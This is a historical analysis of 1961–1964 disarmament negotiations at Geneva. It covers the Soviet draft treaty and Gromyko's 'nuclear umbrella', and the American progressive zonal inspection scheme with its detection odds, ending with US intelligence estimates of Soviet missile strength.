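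American officials had other reasons for submitting the outline. *Memorandum for the Record* (Ewell, 1962) describes a White House staff meeting on 1 March at which McGeorge Bundy wanted the American proposals at Geneva to be "more forthcoming". The government was under growing pressure to produce something concrete, and the British thought Washington could do better. One officer at the meeting complained that Kaysen, who was supposed to find new ideas, did not know what was in the existing plans. The eight non-aligned delegations were also an important audience. Wiesner preferred cuts by type partly because he thought neutral countries would understand them more easily.

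American officials still took the plan seriously. They argued about spare missiles and production lines, which would have mattered little if they had been certain that nobody would carry it out. Gilpatric thought 1963 was the earliest realistic date for starting. The Joint Chiefs knew that inspection of retained arms was "anathema to the Soviets" but would not drop the demand for it to make the treaty easier to negotiate. The Americans were probably prepared to carry out Stage I on their own terms, with little hope that Moscow would agree to them.

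## The Soviet draft treaty of March 1962 and the Gromyko umbrella

On 15 March 1962, the Soviet Union submitted a draft treaty in Geneva for general and complete disarmament in four years. In the first stage, which would last 15 months, states would destroy every missile, aircraft, ship and gun that could deliver a nuclear weapon, and close every military base on foreign soil. They would destroy the nuclear weapons themselves in the second stage and disband their remaining forces in the third.

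Khrushchev had told McCloy the reason for this order in July 1961, arguing that bombs would no longer matter once nobody could deliver them. The American outline, by contrast, would in its first three years cut delivery vehicles by 30 per cent and close no bases.

### The first 15 months

Potyarkin and Kortunov reprint the draft with its later amendments. Article 5 covers missiles of every range, along with their launching pads, silos, guidance instruments and underground depots. Articles 6 to 8 cover military aircraft, surface warships and artillery that could carry nuclear weapons, and submarines of every kind. States would also close or convert the factories and shipyards that made these weapons, but could keep building rockets to explore space.

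Articles 9 and 10 would have closed foreign bases and sent foreign troops home during the same 15 months. A base used by foreign troops counted as foreign even if the host country owned it, so the Western allies could not have kept American bases open by transferring ownership.

From the first day, Article 14 would have confined warships to their own territorial waters and kept aircraft that could carry weapons of mass destruction within national borders. This would have restricted the United States more than the Soviet Union, because its main allies were across an ocean.

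### What inspectors could see

Article 2 required states to accept, with each disarmament measure, "such control measures as are necessary for verification of that measure". An International Disarmament Organization would start work as soon as disarmament began, with its own staff in every country. Moscow therefore accepted the presence of inspectors during disarmament but restricted what they could examine.

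| Subject | What inspectors could do in the first stage | What the first-stage articles did not let them do |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear delivery vehicles | Watch states destroy them and close the factories that made them | Search the rest of the country for hidden ones |
| Troops and conventional weapons | Go where units disbanded and destroyed their weapons | Count the troops and weapons that remained |
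| Nuclear warheads | Nothing | Visit the stocks, or the plants that made nuclear material |

Inspectors could also watch foreign bases being closed, read the central budget records that dealt with the cuts, and examine every space rocket before its launch. In the second stage they could visit uranium mines and any plant that used nuclear material. Under Article 38, they could go to any point in a country at any time only after disarmament was complete.

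Britain's delegate, Godber, told the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament that the Soviet Union attached great importance to the principle that the percentage of inspection must not exceed the percentage of disarmament. Article 2 of the Soviet draft does not mention percentages. The principle would have allowed extensive inspection of delivery vehicles, since states were to destroy all of them in the first stage.

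Article 2 could also support a demand for wider access. Article 5 required a state to have none of these missiles left, and inspectors could not confirm that just by watching it destroy the ones it had declared. The control "necessary for verification" of a total ban would seem to include some right to look for undeclared missiles. The draft treaty set a broad rule in Article 2 but gave inspectors much narrower tasks in the articles that followed.

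### The amendments of July and September 1962

The Soviet Union changed several of its figures that summer. It submitted the new rule on conventional weapons on 16 July. Gromyko proposed the longer timetable and the higher troop ceiling in Geneva on 24 July, and his government wrote them into the draft on 24 September.

| Provision | March 1962 | As amended by September 1962 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole programme | Four years | Five years |
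| First stage | 15 months | 18 months |
| Second stage | 15 months | 24 months |
| American and Soviet forces after the first stage | 1.7 million each | 1.9 million each |
| Conventional weapons destroyed in the first stage | Those of disbanded units and of reserve forces | 30 per cent of every type |
| Conventional weapons destroyed in the second stage | Those of disbanded units | 35 per cent of the original number of every type |

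The new troop ceiling was halfway between the old Soviet figure and the American one. The July amendments also banned large joint exercises by two or more countries and required states to give notice of major troop movements and set up rapid communications between heads of government.

The 30 per cent cut in conventional weapons matched the American proposal, but it also suited the Soviet Union. In the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Two Hundred and Fourteenth Meeting* (1964), the Canadian delegate, Burns, estimates that the first draft would have reduced Soviet forces from about 3.6 million men to 1.7 million, a cut of 53 per cent. Weapons would have fallen in proportion. After the amendment, the Soviet Union would have lost nearly half its men but less than a third of its tanks.

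The change also made inspection harder. Inspectors can watch a division disband and destroy its tanks, but they can check a percentage cut only if they know the total. Article 2 required states to supply the information needed for each stage, but the amendment gave inspectors no new right to compare a state's declaration with the weapons it kept.

### The Western objections

The Western delegates thought that NATO depended on nuclear weapons and American troops in Europe to offset the larger Soviet-bloc armies. The first stage of the Soviet draft would remove nearly all of that protection in little more than a year and leave 70 per cent of the tanks in place.

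Burns illustrated this with figures from the Institute for Strategic Studies, leaving out American, British and Canadian forces because they would have gone home. The Soviet Union and its allies had about 40,850 tanks against 5,800 for the remaining European members of NATO. After a 30 per cent cut they would have had about 28,500 against 4,100, or 7 to 1. They would have had 9,000 tactical aircraft against 1,730, or roughly 5 to 1.

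NATO would have been worse off because the stage that included the percentage cut also removed the three countries' forces and the nuclear weapons behind them. The cut itself did not cause this imbalance, since the ratio in tanks was already 7 to 1 without those forces. The figures also appear to count every Soviet tank, including any in Asia. But even half of the Soviet-bloc total would have outnumbered European NATO by more than three to one, so the objection holds even if the figures are far off.

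The American delegate, Foster, added that the draft would require states to destroy all missile-carrying submarines, on which the United States relied much more than the Soviet Union did. They would also have to destroy many ships and aircraft that the Americans considered conventional but the Soviets counted as delivery vehicles.

The Soviet delegate, Tsarapkin, answered that the plan would weaken his side just as much, and that both powers would end the stage with 1.9 million men. The totals would have been equal, but the American soldiers would have been across the Atlantic. Burns complained that Zorin had made the same argument in 1962 by counting soldiers and ignoring geography.

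Better inspection would not have answered this objection. Tsarapkin quoted Burns as having said in March 1963 that the Soviet plan would be unacceptable even with adequate verification and equal forces. Burns replied that he did not quite recognise his arguments and suspected a problem with the translation. Whatever Burns had said, a NATO government that believed his tank figures had reason to refuse the first stage even if it fully trusted the inspectors.

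The danger of hidden missiles was directly a problem of inspection. Foster said that the draft did nothing to stop a state from keeping or making weapons at undeclared sites. Even a few hidden missiles could have been decisive, because states would keep their warheads until the second stage.

American and Soviet delegates disagreed about what the world would look like after the first stage of disarmament. In the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Sixty-Third Meeting* (1962), India's delegate, Lall, said that the American delegate, Dean, and the Soviet delegate, Zorin, had just painted entirely different pictures of it, and that in an art gallery he would have bought neither. He blamed distrust and asked both sides to move from their positions.

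Lall also thought delegates should not dwell on the end of the first stage, because it would be only one moment in a continuous process. That was too hopeful, since the process might have stopped after the first stage.

### The umbrella

Gromyko offered a partial remedy in the Soviet statement to the UN General Assembly on 21 September 1962. He said the Americans had argued that states would still need "some kind of protective umbrella" while they disarmed. He did not think the argument was justified, but he was ready to make an exception to the first stage.

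Only the United States and the Soviet Union could keep a small, agreed number of intercontinental missiles, anti-missile missiles and anti-aircraft missiles. The amended draft of 24 September required both powers to keep them on their own territory and to destroy them by the end of the second stage. Everything else that could deliver a nuclear weapon would still be eliminated in the first stage, including British and French weapons, all submarines and all bombers. Delegates later called this the "nuclear umbrella" or the Gromyko proposal.

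Gromyko said the missiles would protect against anyone who hid missiles or combat aircraft in breach of the treaty. He described such cheating as a Western worry, though the Soviet government had warned in 1955 that inspectors could not find hidden bombs. He still defended the original order of steps, under which nuclear weapons would soon lie "like worthless stuff, in depots".

The new text let the two powers keep some missiles during the second stage, but it did not exempt the warheads for those missiles from Article 22, which required states to destroy all nuclear weapons in that stage. If the warheads were destroyed first, the umbrella would have consisted of missiles without nuclear warheads.

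Gromyko spent much of the same speech on Cuba and denied that Soviet help to the island threatened the United States. Less than a month later, American aircraft photographed Soviet nuclear missiles there. Western governments could take the discovery as proof that the Soviet Union would deploy missiles in secret, but it also showed that aerial photography could sometimes find them.

### The extension to the end of disarmament

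The Soviet Union later agreed that the two powers could keep their missiles until the end of the third stage. Potyarkin and Kortunov date this amendment to 28 April 1965, but the offer was older. The Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the One Hundred and Seventy-Third Meeting* (1964) shows delegates already debating it on 10 March 1964. The Czechoslovak delegate, Klusak, later quoted a New Zealand speaker who said that Moscow had announced it on 19 September at the General Assembly's eighteenth session, which met in 1963. April 1965 is probably the date of a revised text.

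That text also closed the gap over warheads by letting the two powers keep the nuclear warheads for their remaining missiles and destroy both together at the end.

The extension brought the Soviet plan closer to the American one, under which some nuclear weapons would also last into the final stage. The two governments now disagreed mainly about how many delivery vehicles they should keep until then. Klusak complained that the Americans had not changed their position on this at all since April 1962. They had kept the 30 per cent cut, but he overlooked their amendment of August 1962, which tightened the rules on replacing old missiles.

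### Ten missiles each

An invented example shows why the method of reduction mattered. Suppose that the United States has 100 missiles and the Soviet Union has 25.

| | United States | Soviet Union | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before disarmament | 100 | 25 | 4 to 1 |
| After a 30 per cent cut | 70 | 17 or 18 | About 4 to 1 |
| With an umbrella of 10 each | 10 | 10 | 1 to 1 |

The umbrella removes the American lead that a percentage cut would keep, because the United States gives up 90 missiles and the Soviet Union 15. An American delegate made the same point in December 1962, in remarks that Tsarapkin later read back to the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament. The delegate said that if both sides kept equal numbers of missiles, the West would lose its "quantitative superiority" and all the bombers and submarines in which it was ahead.

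The umbrella also reduces what a state can gain by cheating. Suppose one side secretly keeps five missiles. If the treaty allows none, it can threaten a rival that has no missiles to answer with. If the treaty allows ten each, the cheat has 15, but the rival's ten are still enough to destroy several cities in reply. Inspectors then don't have to find every hidden missile, as long as they can stop a state from hiding so many that its rival's ten would no longer deter it.

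This works only if enough of the rival's ten missiles would survive an attack. The cheat could fire ten of its fifteen missiles at the rival's ten declared launching pads. If eight hit, the rival would have two missiles left and the cheat would have five. Two might still be enough to deter an attack, but a government would be nervous about relying on them.

Moscow never told the committee how many missiles each side could keep. Tsarapkin wanted a number small enough that neither side could start and wage a nuclear war, and said that experts could settle it once the West had accepted the principle. But to deter an attacker, the missiles also had to threaten terrible damage, and it is hard to find a number that meets both conditions. Burns assumed that states would destroy 90 to 95 per cent of all delivery vehicles in the first stage.

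The Romanian delegate, Dumitrescu, made a different argument against percentage cuts. By his figures, the United States had more than 500 long-range missiles in early 1964 and planned to have about 1,200 in 1965. If a treaty took effect that year, a 30 per cent cut would leave it with 840 at the end of the first stage in 1968, more than it had when he spoke.

His arithmetic was right, but it assumed that the Americans would go on building until the treaty began. President Johnson had proposed in January 1964 that both sides freeze their numbers of strategic delivery vehicles. The Italian delegate, Cavalletti, argued that the American build-up was the best reason to agree to a freeze quickly. Dumitrescu had already argued, in effect, that a freeze was not disarmament, and had pointed out that Britain still intended to build its five missile submarines.

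### Inspecting the umbrella

By February 1964 Tsarapkin had offered to let inspectors stay at the launching pads of the permitted missiles from the beginning of the second stage. They would check that there were no more pads than missiles, and he said they would notice any preparation for an attack.

This was a considerable change from Zorin's position in 1961, because these inspectors would be watching armaments that the Soviet Union was keeping. But the offer covered only a few declared sites and began only after the first stage, when the other missiles were supposed to be gone, so it would not have helped anyone check the first stage itself.

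Britain's delegate, Sir Paul Mason, told the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament in March that the Soviets were confusing two problems. Inspectors at a launch pad can count the missiles a state has declared, but they learn nothing about those hidden elsewhere. Cavalletti asked how anyone would look for hidden missiles during the first stage, and whether inspectors could visit declared missile factories. He said he had received no answer to either question. The draft already let inspectors watch those factories shut down, so his first question was the harder one.

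Mason also asked why the umbrella left out missiles on submarines. Tsarapkin had said that inspectors could not monitor submarines at sea. Mason answered that submarines come into port, where inspectors could count their missiles. More importantly, he said, an enemy could not easily find submarines at sea, so they would survive a surprise attack and make it pointless.

Tsarapkin called submarine missiles "purely aggressive weapons" because they could approach a country unnoticed. Mason's case for them was stronger, given how small the umbrella was meant to be. If each side has ten missiles on land and inspectors know where they all are, the other side probably knows too. But Mason had no good answer to the problem of undeclared submarines, and he admitted that hidden missiles at sea were as serious a problem as hidden missiles on land.

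Tsarapkin and Mason also disagreed about anti-missile missiles. Tsarapkin regarded them as a shield against hidden missiles. Mason feared that one side might develop a much better defence than the other before disarmament began, then attack and shoot down the few missiles fired in return. In the invented example, a defence that could stop two missiles would be enough.

Tsarapkin replied that a weapon which destroys missiles over one's own territory is purely defensive, and he accused Mason of wanting countries to be helpless. Equally good defences would have protected both sides against cheating, but nobody could guarantee that they would be equal. The fewer missiles the umbrella contained, the weaker the defence needed to stop them.

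### Why there was no working group

In March 1964 India suggested handing the details to a working group. Zorin agreed in June, provided that the committee first approved the umbrella as the basis for eliminating delivery vehicles. He would let the group discuss the number, type and power of the missiles, where to put them, how to inspect them and in what order to destroy them at the end.

The Western governments were willing to discuss the umbrella in a working group but would not accept its principle beforehand. Cavalletti thought it more logical to study the problems first and decide afterwards. Tsarapkin saw no point in discussing the details of a plan that the other side had already rejected.

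India's delegate, R. K. Nehru, looked for wording that both could accept. The Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the One Hundred and Ninety-Fourth Meeting* (1964) records his suggestion of 30 June that the group examine proposals from any delegation. The aim would be to reduce each side to a minimum deterrent "at the earliest practicable stage" and keep it there until the end of disarmament. He did not say which stage that was, or whether the two sides should keep equal numbers.

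This was a sensible attempt at compromise, because it would have let the experts decide how fast the cuts could go. But it required the Western governments to accept a minimum deterrent as the goal for most of the disarmament process, and they had not. In August the British delegate, Thomas, said it was unreasonable to expect states to destroy so much of their main protection so quickly "without first establishing a much higher degree of confidence". The Soviet delegates continued to insist on destroying all but the umbrella in the first stage.

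The terms of reference would therefore have settled the main dispute before the experts met. If the committee adopted the Soviet condition, the West would have conceded the order of reductions and could bargain only over numbers. Otherwise, Moscow would have to explain its numbers and inspection arrangements to governments that could still reject the whole idea.

On 8 September 1964, with only two meetings left in the session, Tsarapkin told the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament that it could no longer expect to break the deadlock that year. Burns said a new approach was most likely to come from partial measures.

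## Progressive zonal inspection: sampling as a compromise

The Gromyko umbrella would have left so few missiles that inspectors could have watched them all. The American outline of April 1962 would have left hundreds, so the United States needed a way to check what states kept without revealing where everything was. It suggested progressive zonal inspection, in which each country would divide itself into zones and inspectors would enter a growing share of them as disarmament advanced, with others choosing the zones. This was one of the plan's more noticeable features, and Reuter mentioned it in a three-sentence report published in The Press as *New Arms Plan* (1962).

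### Louis Sohn's territories

Finkelstein credits the idea to Louis Sohn, a professor of law at Harvard, and calls it ingenious. The Harvard Crimson's *Sohn Discusses Arms Control* reports a campus talk in which Sohn explained an early version. He thought both governments wanted disarmament and disagreed only about the means. Moscow wanted inspection to grow in proportion to disarmament, so that a 10 per cent cut in arms would bring 10 per cent more inspection. Sohn proposed to achieve this by disarming one territory at a time. Each country would spread its arms over ten equal territories, the other country would pick one, and all the arms there would be eliminated under full inspection.

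This is like having one child cut a cake and the other choose a piece. A government that put its best forces in one territory could lose them all in the first round, so it has reason to spread them evenly.

Sohn kept revising the scheme. *Compendium of Arms Control Verification Proposals* (Crawford, Cleminson and colleagues, 1982), a catalogue from the Canadian defence department, summarises several versions, which differ a good deal in how much a state has to reveal before it destroys anything.

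| Version | What the state declares at the start | What happens in the chosen zone |
|---|---|---|
| Territorial arms control | Sites for permanent inspection; weapons totals for the country and each region | The state lists its weapons in detail, and inspectors check the list and supervise the cuts |
| Zonal disarmament | No inventory | Inspectors seal the borders, the state removes all its forces and weapons, and inspectors then enter to check |
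| Zonal inspection | The total in each zone and the location of arms factories | The state gives a detailed inventory, and inspectors check it |
| Minimum deterrent | No inventory | The state has about a month to destroy everything above an agreed number, and inspectors then check what is left |

The American outline is closest to the third version. Sohn wrote the fourth for a summer study at Woods Hole and published it in November 1962. Unlike the others, it has the advantage of hiding how many weapons a state had owned, because inspectors would arrive only after the state had destroyed an unknown number. A state with fewer missiles than its rival could disarm without admitting that it had fewer.

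Sohn and the lawyer Grenville Clark also put zones into a complete draft treaty. Every six months for five years, inspectors would open one of ten zones and each country would cut its forces by a tenth. Until the five years were over, aircraft could survey only the zones that inspectors had reached.

Other American writers wanted to widen access gradually by different means. L. S. Rodberg would have opened every large area to inspection from the outset but kept the number of inspectors small at first. Bloomfield and Henkin would have initially closed only the most sensitive areas, with inspectors watching their perimeters, then opened them to arranged tours and later to unannounced ones. Kennedy's adviser Wiesner published a plan in 1961 that combined random ground inspection with phasing by area. The idea was therefore familiar in the White House before the Americans submitted their outline.

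### The clause in the American outline

The text from the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency describes the following procedure.

1. Each state divides its territory into an agreed number of zones.
2. At the start of each step, which in Stage I means each year, it declares the total armaments, forces and restricted activities in every zone. It does not say exactly where they are.
3. Other states choose which zones to inspect. Neither the inspected state nor its allies have a say.
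4. The state then gives the exact locations of everything it declared in the chosen zones.
5. Inspectors search those zones from the air and on the ground, with precautions against undeclared movements in or out.
6. A zone stays open once inspectors have been through it, and by the end of Stage III they have covered the whole country.

The outline offered all this only as an example of what the parties might agree. It left open the number of zones, how many of them inspectors would open in Stage I, and the timetable. It committed only to the general principle that the extent of inspection would depend on the amount of disarmament and on the risk to the other parties if one cheated.

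Those two tests can give different answers, and the drafters did not say which should prevail. The first is close to the Soviet principle that inspection should not run ahead of disarmament. The second could justify extensive inspection for a small cut if a few hidden weapons would be dangerous enough.

A hypothetical case shows why the scheme might have satisfied both sides. Suppose a state has 1,000 missiles spread evenly over 20 zones, and inspectors open 30 per cent of the zones during Stage I. By the end of the stage the state has 700 missiles, 35 in each zone, and six zones are open. Inspectors know where 210 of the missiles are, but not the other 490. If the treaty then collapsed, the state would have exposed less than a third of its remaining force, whereas a full count would have exposed all 700 missiles.

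The other side gets some protection against cheating, because a government that has hidden missiles cannot tell which zones inspectors will open next. It also gets this protection during the reductions, as Western governments had wanted.

Britain's delegate, Godber, recommended the scheme to Zorin on these grounds in April. He told the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament that if states had eliminated 10 per cent of their armaments, 10 per cent of the zones would be open to inspection, and at 20 per cent, 20 per cent would be open. Since that met the Soviet principle exactly, he thought Moscow should either accept it or propose something else. He said that calling every check on remaining weapons espionage put the other delegations "in an impossible position", and he suggested that a sub-committee study the question.

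### The chance of finding a violation

How much protection the scheme offers depends on how likely inspectors are to open a zone where something is wrong. Suppose there are N zones, violations in k of them, and inspectors open n zones at random. Suppose also that inspecting a guilty zone always reveals the violation. Write C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things from a. Inspectors can choose their zones in C(N, n) ways, and C(N−k, n) of those choices miss every guilty zone. The chance of finding at least one violation is therefore

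1 − C(N−k, n) / C(N, n).

Inspectors can choose six of 20 zones in 38,760 ways. If three zones contain violations, 12,376 of those choices miss all three, so inspectors would find something about 68 per cent of the time. The table applies Godber's rule to the cuts in the American outline, which would have removed 10 per cent of major armaments in each of the first three years and 65 per cent by the end of Stage II. The last column no longer assumes perfect inspection and gives inspectors only an even chance of noticing the violation in each zone they inspect that contains one.

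| Point in the programme | Zones opened, of 20 | Violation in one zone | Violations in three zones | Three zones, imperfect inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of year 1 | 2 | 10% | 28% | 15% |
| End of year 2 | 4 | 20% | 51% | 28% |
| End of Stage I | 6 | 30% | 68% | 39% |
| End of Stage II | 13 | 65% | 97% | 70% |
| End of Stage III | 20 | 100% | 100% | 88% |

The odds of detection are poor in the first year, when an undiscovered violation would do the least harm, and improve as disarmament goes on. But they may not improve fast enough. At the end of Stage II, each side would have about a third of its original arms, and a cheating side that had kept everything in one zone would still have a 35 per cent chance of escaping notice.

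The number of zones, which the outline left open, has little effect on these figures. If inspectors open 30 per cent of the zones and three zones contain violations, the chance of discovery is 71 per cent with 10 zones and 66 per cent with 100. It matters much more whether the violations are in one zone or several.

A government that cheated would therefore be less likely to be caught if it kept everything in one place, though a single unlucky draw would then expose all of it. How far a 30 per cent risk would deter a government depends on what it expects to happen if it is caught, which the formula does not cover.

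### What other work on sampling added

American researchers had been studying sampling for several years, mainly because full inspection would have been very expensive. Melman (1958), in *Inspection for Disarmament*, argued that flawless inspection was neither possible nor necessary, since a system worked if it made evasion extremely difficult. He was considering large-scale violations, and estimated that devastating one of the larger land areas would take 200 to 400 long-range missiles, which would take 40,000 to 80,000 man-years of labour to build.

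In a paper for the same volume, which Crawford and colleagues summarise, Herbert Solomon applied sampling to metalworking plants and biological laboratories. He divided the sites into groups with a high, moderate or low chance of evasion and worked out how many to visit in each group for a given cost. Unlike a purely random draw, this kind of sampling uses what inspectors already suspect.

The physicist Bernard Feld made a stronger claim in a lecture in 1968. He imagined 200 missile sites, with an even chance of finding a given missile at a given site. Inspectors could visit only five of the sites, but he said their chance of missing a violation would be 3 per cent. That figure is one half to the fifth power, so it seems to assume that every site has something to find. If only 20 of the 200 sites contained a violation, the five visits would find one about 23 per cent of the time. Feld was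 right that small samples can be powerful, but only against widespread cheating. He also warned that keeping the sample random would be hard when the inspected state was trying to hide something.

Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin, in a passage that Finkelstein quotes, explained that arms inspection differs from ordinary quality control because a government, unlike a batch of light bulbs, can react to being tested. Once inspectors have used up a fixed quota of visits, a government can cheat safely until the next period begins. It can even create false alarms to make them use up the quota. Zonal inspection is less vulnerable to this trick because the zones stay open after the first search.

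Bloomfield and Henkin suggested a way to learn more from each visit. Every declared weapon would carry a serial number, and inspectors would have a master list. A single weapon without a listed number, or two with the same number, would prove a violation, so inspectors would no longer need to count all the weapons in an area. This method suits sampling well and would also have revealed less about how many weapons were in each place.

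There was much less practical experience than theory. One experiment tested whether inspectors could check a factory's declared past output by studying its current operations. Cyrus Derman and Morton Klein observed a manufacturing plant for 13 weeks and fitted a statistical model to its inputs and output. They found the method inadequate for verifying a declaration. The model would have missed any output that the plant regularly set aside, including while they were watching.

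### The Inspection Study Group

The American government finished its main study of zonal inspection in August 1962, four months after proposing the scheme in Geneva. The State Department's *Report of the Inspection Study Group* presents the findings of an interagency team also known as the Foster Panel. When Foster sent the report to McGeorge Bundy, he called it the most thorough study of inspection so far, but said its estimate of what zonal inspection would require was "only illustrative". The Americans therefore probably could not have told Zorin how many inspectors to expect if he had accepted the scheme in April.

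The group thought existing technology could support an inspection system, but nobody could say how much inspection was enough until someone took the equipment "off the shelf, into the field" and tested it under realistic conditions. The arrangements in the group's appendix were probably more thorough than necessary, and only these tests would show which parts to drop.

The group observed that zonal inspection is itself a form of sampling, and suggested sampling within each zone as well. Inspectors could concentrate on critical components, meaning the parts, people or stages of production essential to making or distributing a weapon. The group wanted to leave this choice to the inspectors, because a government could plan around any list of components the treaty limited them to. The group did not study the statistics of sampling, so its report contains no calculation of the odds.

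A government that learned which zone the inspectors had chosen might try to move things out before they arrived. In one version of his plan, Sohn dealt with this by stationing teams on the borders of every region before anyone chose a zone. The group found that this would take far too many inspectors and proposed sealing only the chosen zone.

That left a gap between the announcement and the inspectors' arrival. The group hoped to shorten it by careful planning, and to stop traffic out of the zone for a few hours while aircraft kept watch. The whole inspection force would go to the boundary before starting its regular work. Even so, transport would need more inspectors than any other task. The figures in the table above assume that violations stay where they are, so they would be too optimistic if violations could be moved out of the zone.

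The group also worried that a state might draw its zones to suit itself, much as politicians draw electoral districts. Finkelstein had noticed the same weakness in the outline, which let each government define its own zones, and he expected governments to use this freedom to protect their security as far as they could. The group wanted rules for drawing zones that would balance this danger against the need for efficient inspection.

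The group thought American intelligence could probably check Soviet declarations about strategic aircraft, fixed launch sites, large warships and missile submarines, but was much less sure it could check the number of missiles, especially those on mobile launchers. Zonal inspection would therefore have been most useful for finding spare and mobile missiles, which were also the easiest to move before inspectors sealed a zone's boundary.

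### The Soviet reply

In public the Soviet delegates mostly repeated their general case against "control over armaments". Zorin told Godber that he was willing to study other states' proposals, but on 24 April he again called inspection of retained forces a form of espionage. By June the American delegate, Dean, was discouraged. He says in the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Fifty-Second Meeting* (1962) that the Americans had devised the zones to meet Soviet fears about secrecy and had "apparently been unsuccessful so far".

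Dean thought these fears might be real, and older than the current talks. He also remarked that Moscow could be calm about American cheating because the American press would probably expose it. The Soviet Union had no such press, so inspection would reveal much more there than in the United States. He was explaining Soviet attitudes, but this also helps explain why opening equal numbers of zones would not have exposed both countries equally.

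Khrushchev gave a more specific answer on 25 July, when the American ambassador, Thompson, asked why Moscow had not seriously considered the zones. According to a State Department editorial note, Khrushchev replied that the Soviet Union had only a limited number of rocket bases, that the Americans knew where they were, and that they could easily arrange to inspect them all. Thompson answered that with a 30 per cent cut the Americans could inspect only 30 per cent of the zones, but Khrushchev seemed unconvinced.

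He had a point. The outline let other states choose the zones, so if the bases were in five of 20 zones and the Americans knew which five, six choices would be enough to open them all in Stage I, with one left over. Inspectors limited to 30 per cent of the territory could see more than 30 per cent of the missiles if the missiles were concentrated and the inspectors knew where to look. Finkelstein saw the same possibility, noting that the outline did not require a random choice and that governments with good intelligence would try to steer it.

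Drawing the zones by lot would have removed most of this problem. In the same example, a random draw of six zones would include all five bases about once in 2,600 attempts, and one or two on average. The Americans would have given up the advantage of choosing zones where they suspected something, but the scheme would have matched Godber's description much better. A state could also have spread its missiles more evenly before the treaty began, as Sohn had expected, though moving fixed launch sites is slow and expensive.

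Khrushchev's second objection was harder to answer. He said the Americans would have to know the total Soviet strength to know what a 30 per cent reduction was. Thompson replied that they would not have to inspect all of it. That was true, but each state had to declare a figure for every zone at the beginning, so anyone could add up the figures and learn how many missiles it had, though not where they were.

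Thompson came to think that the number of missiles mattered more than their location. After leaving Moscow he reported that Khrushchev was obsessed with the idea that the Americans wanted to locate his missiles, but that "probably more important he wants to conceal his relative weakness". This is only one ambassador's impression, but it fits the facts well, since the United States was far ahead in missiles while Soviet speakers claimed the lead. It also helps explain why Khrushchev said the Americans already knew where his bases were, which would be odd if their location were his main secret.

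He also complained that the Americans wanted to take away the weapon with which he could hit them while keeping their own overseas bases, an objection that no inspection system could have resolved.

### Why the scheme went no further

By the summer of 1963, some American officials doubted that they needed to count retained weapons in the first stage. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, July 8, among Meeting of Committee of Principals* records a discussion held shortly before Averell Harriman left for talks in Moscow. Wiesner said the inspection terms in the American outline appeared unacceptable to the Soviet Union. He thought it might be enough to inspect factories and watch weapons being destroyed for a cut of 30 per cent, and possibly 50. A difference of 15 per cent either way in the number of missiles no longer seemed very significant to him.

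This was close to what the Soviet Union had been offering for the first stage of its own plan. McCone, the director of the CIA, disagreed. He said that the United States could not accurately determine from intelligence how many weapons the Soviet Union had kept, that his agency knew nothing about Soviet capacity to reload missile launchers, and that there had to be an acceptable way to verify what remained. Foster asked why the government could rely on intelligence when it built up its forces but not when it reduced them. McNamara answered that the government had allowed a safety factor of 100 per cent when it built them up.

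The table of odds partly supports Wiesner. The Americans would have learned least from zonal inspection during Stage I, when not knowing was also least dangerous to them, and it would have become valuable in Stage II. But Moscow objected most to what zonal inspection required on the first day. The Americans could have postponed the zones until the cuts were deeper, but they would then have started the deeper cuts without a checked inventory.

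Crawford and colleagues describe progressive and zonal inspection as a serious attempt to deal with a real conflict, but suspect that it was too complex for governments to adopt with enthusiasm. The problems of transport and boundaries partly support this view, but complexity does not seem to have stopped the idea in 1962. The delegates do not appear to have got as far as bargaining over the number of zones, who would draw them or how to choose among them. When Godber asked for a Soviet counter-proposal, the Soviets repeated their old charge of espionage. The Americans had offered an example without figures and had not yet finished studying it.

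So the scheme was never seriously negotiated, although Khrushchev's two objections deserved an answer. A random draw would have largely met the first. Sohn's minimum-deterrent version might have met the second, because a state would have destroyed its surplus before anyone counted. But that version required both sides to agree on how many missiles each could keep in every zone. If the numbers were equal, the United States would have lost its lead, which was also its objection to the Gromyko umbrella. The form of inspection that best protected Soviet secrets was therefore tied to a kind of reduction that Washington did not want.

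## Why each side wanted its own order

On 21 September 1961, the day after Washington and Moscow published the McCloy–Zorin principles, American intelligence agencies issued a secret estimate, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), which the State Department has since published. For several years many Americans had feared a "missile gap", with the Soviet Union pulling far ahead in intercontinental missiles. The agencies now thought it had only 10 to 25 launchers that could fire at the United States. Having so few gave Moscow good reason to keep inspectors from counting them.

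### What Soviet secrecy protected

The American figures fell steeply within a year. An internal CIA paper of May 1961, *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack*, records what the agencies had predicted in 1960. In *Memorandum from Gen. Cabell to Gen. Taylor, September 6*, Cabell, the acting director of the CIA, gives the official estimate of June 1961, on which the agencies disagreed, and adds that it was probably too high.

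| Estimate | Soviet intercontinental launchers in 1961 | Forecast for mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force, 1960 | 200 | 700 |
| CIA, 1960 | 150 | 400 |
| Army and Navy, 1960 | 50 | 200 |
| Official estimate, June 1961 | 50 to 100 | – |
| Air Force dissent, September 1961 | About 50 | About 250 |
| Other agencies, September 1961 | 10 to 25 | 75 to 125 |

The last forecast was close to a later estimate in the State Department records, which gives 105 to 120 working launchers in October 1963, about 20 of them in hardened silos.

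In the published text of the September estimate, the source of the new evidence is blacked out. Much of it was film from Corona, the American reconnaissance satellite, which first returned photographs in August 1960. The military writer Gresham says the analysts also drew on Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer spying for the West. The analysts could now list five confirmed or possible complexes for intercontinental missiles, two of which nobody had suspected, and about 50 sites for medium-range missiles between the Baltic and southern Ukraine. Most if not all of the medium-range missiles used fixed sites, although the analysts had thought they were mobile.

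Secrecy had helped Moscow partly by hiding this weakness. Cabell wrote that Soviet propaganda had "assiduously cultivated an image of great ICBM strength", relying on the country's successes in space. In July 1961, according to the *Record of a Conversation Between N. S. Khrushchev with J. McCloy*, Khrushchev said approvingly that Kennedy had told him "Our forces are equal". At the time Khrushchev was threatening to end Western rights in Berlin, and an inspector's count of his launchers would have weakened the threat.

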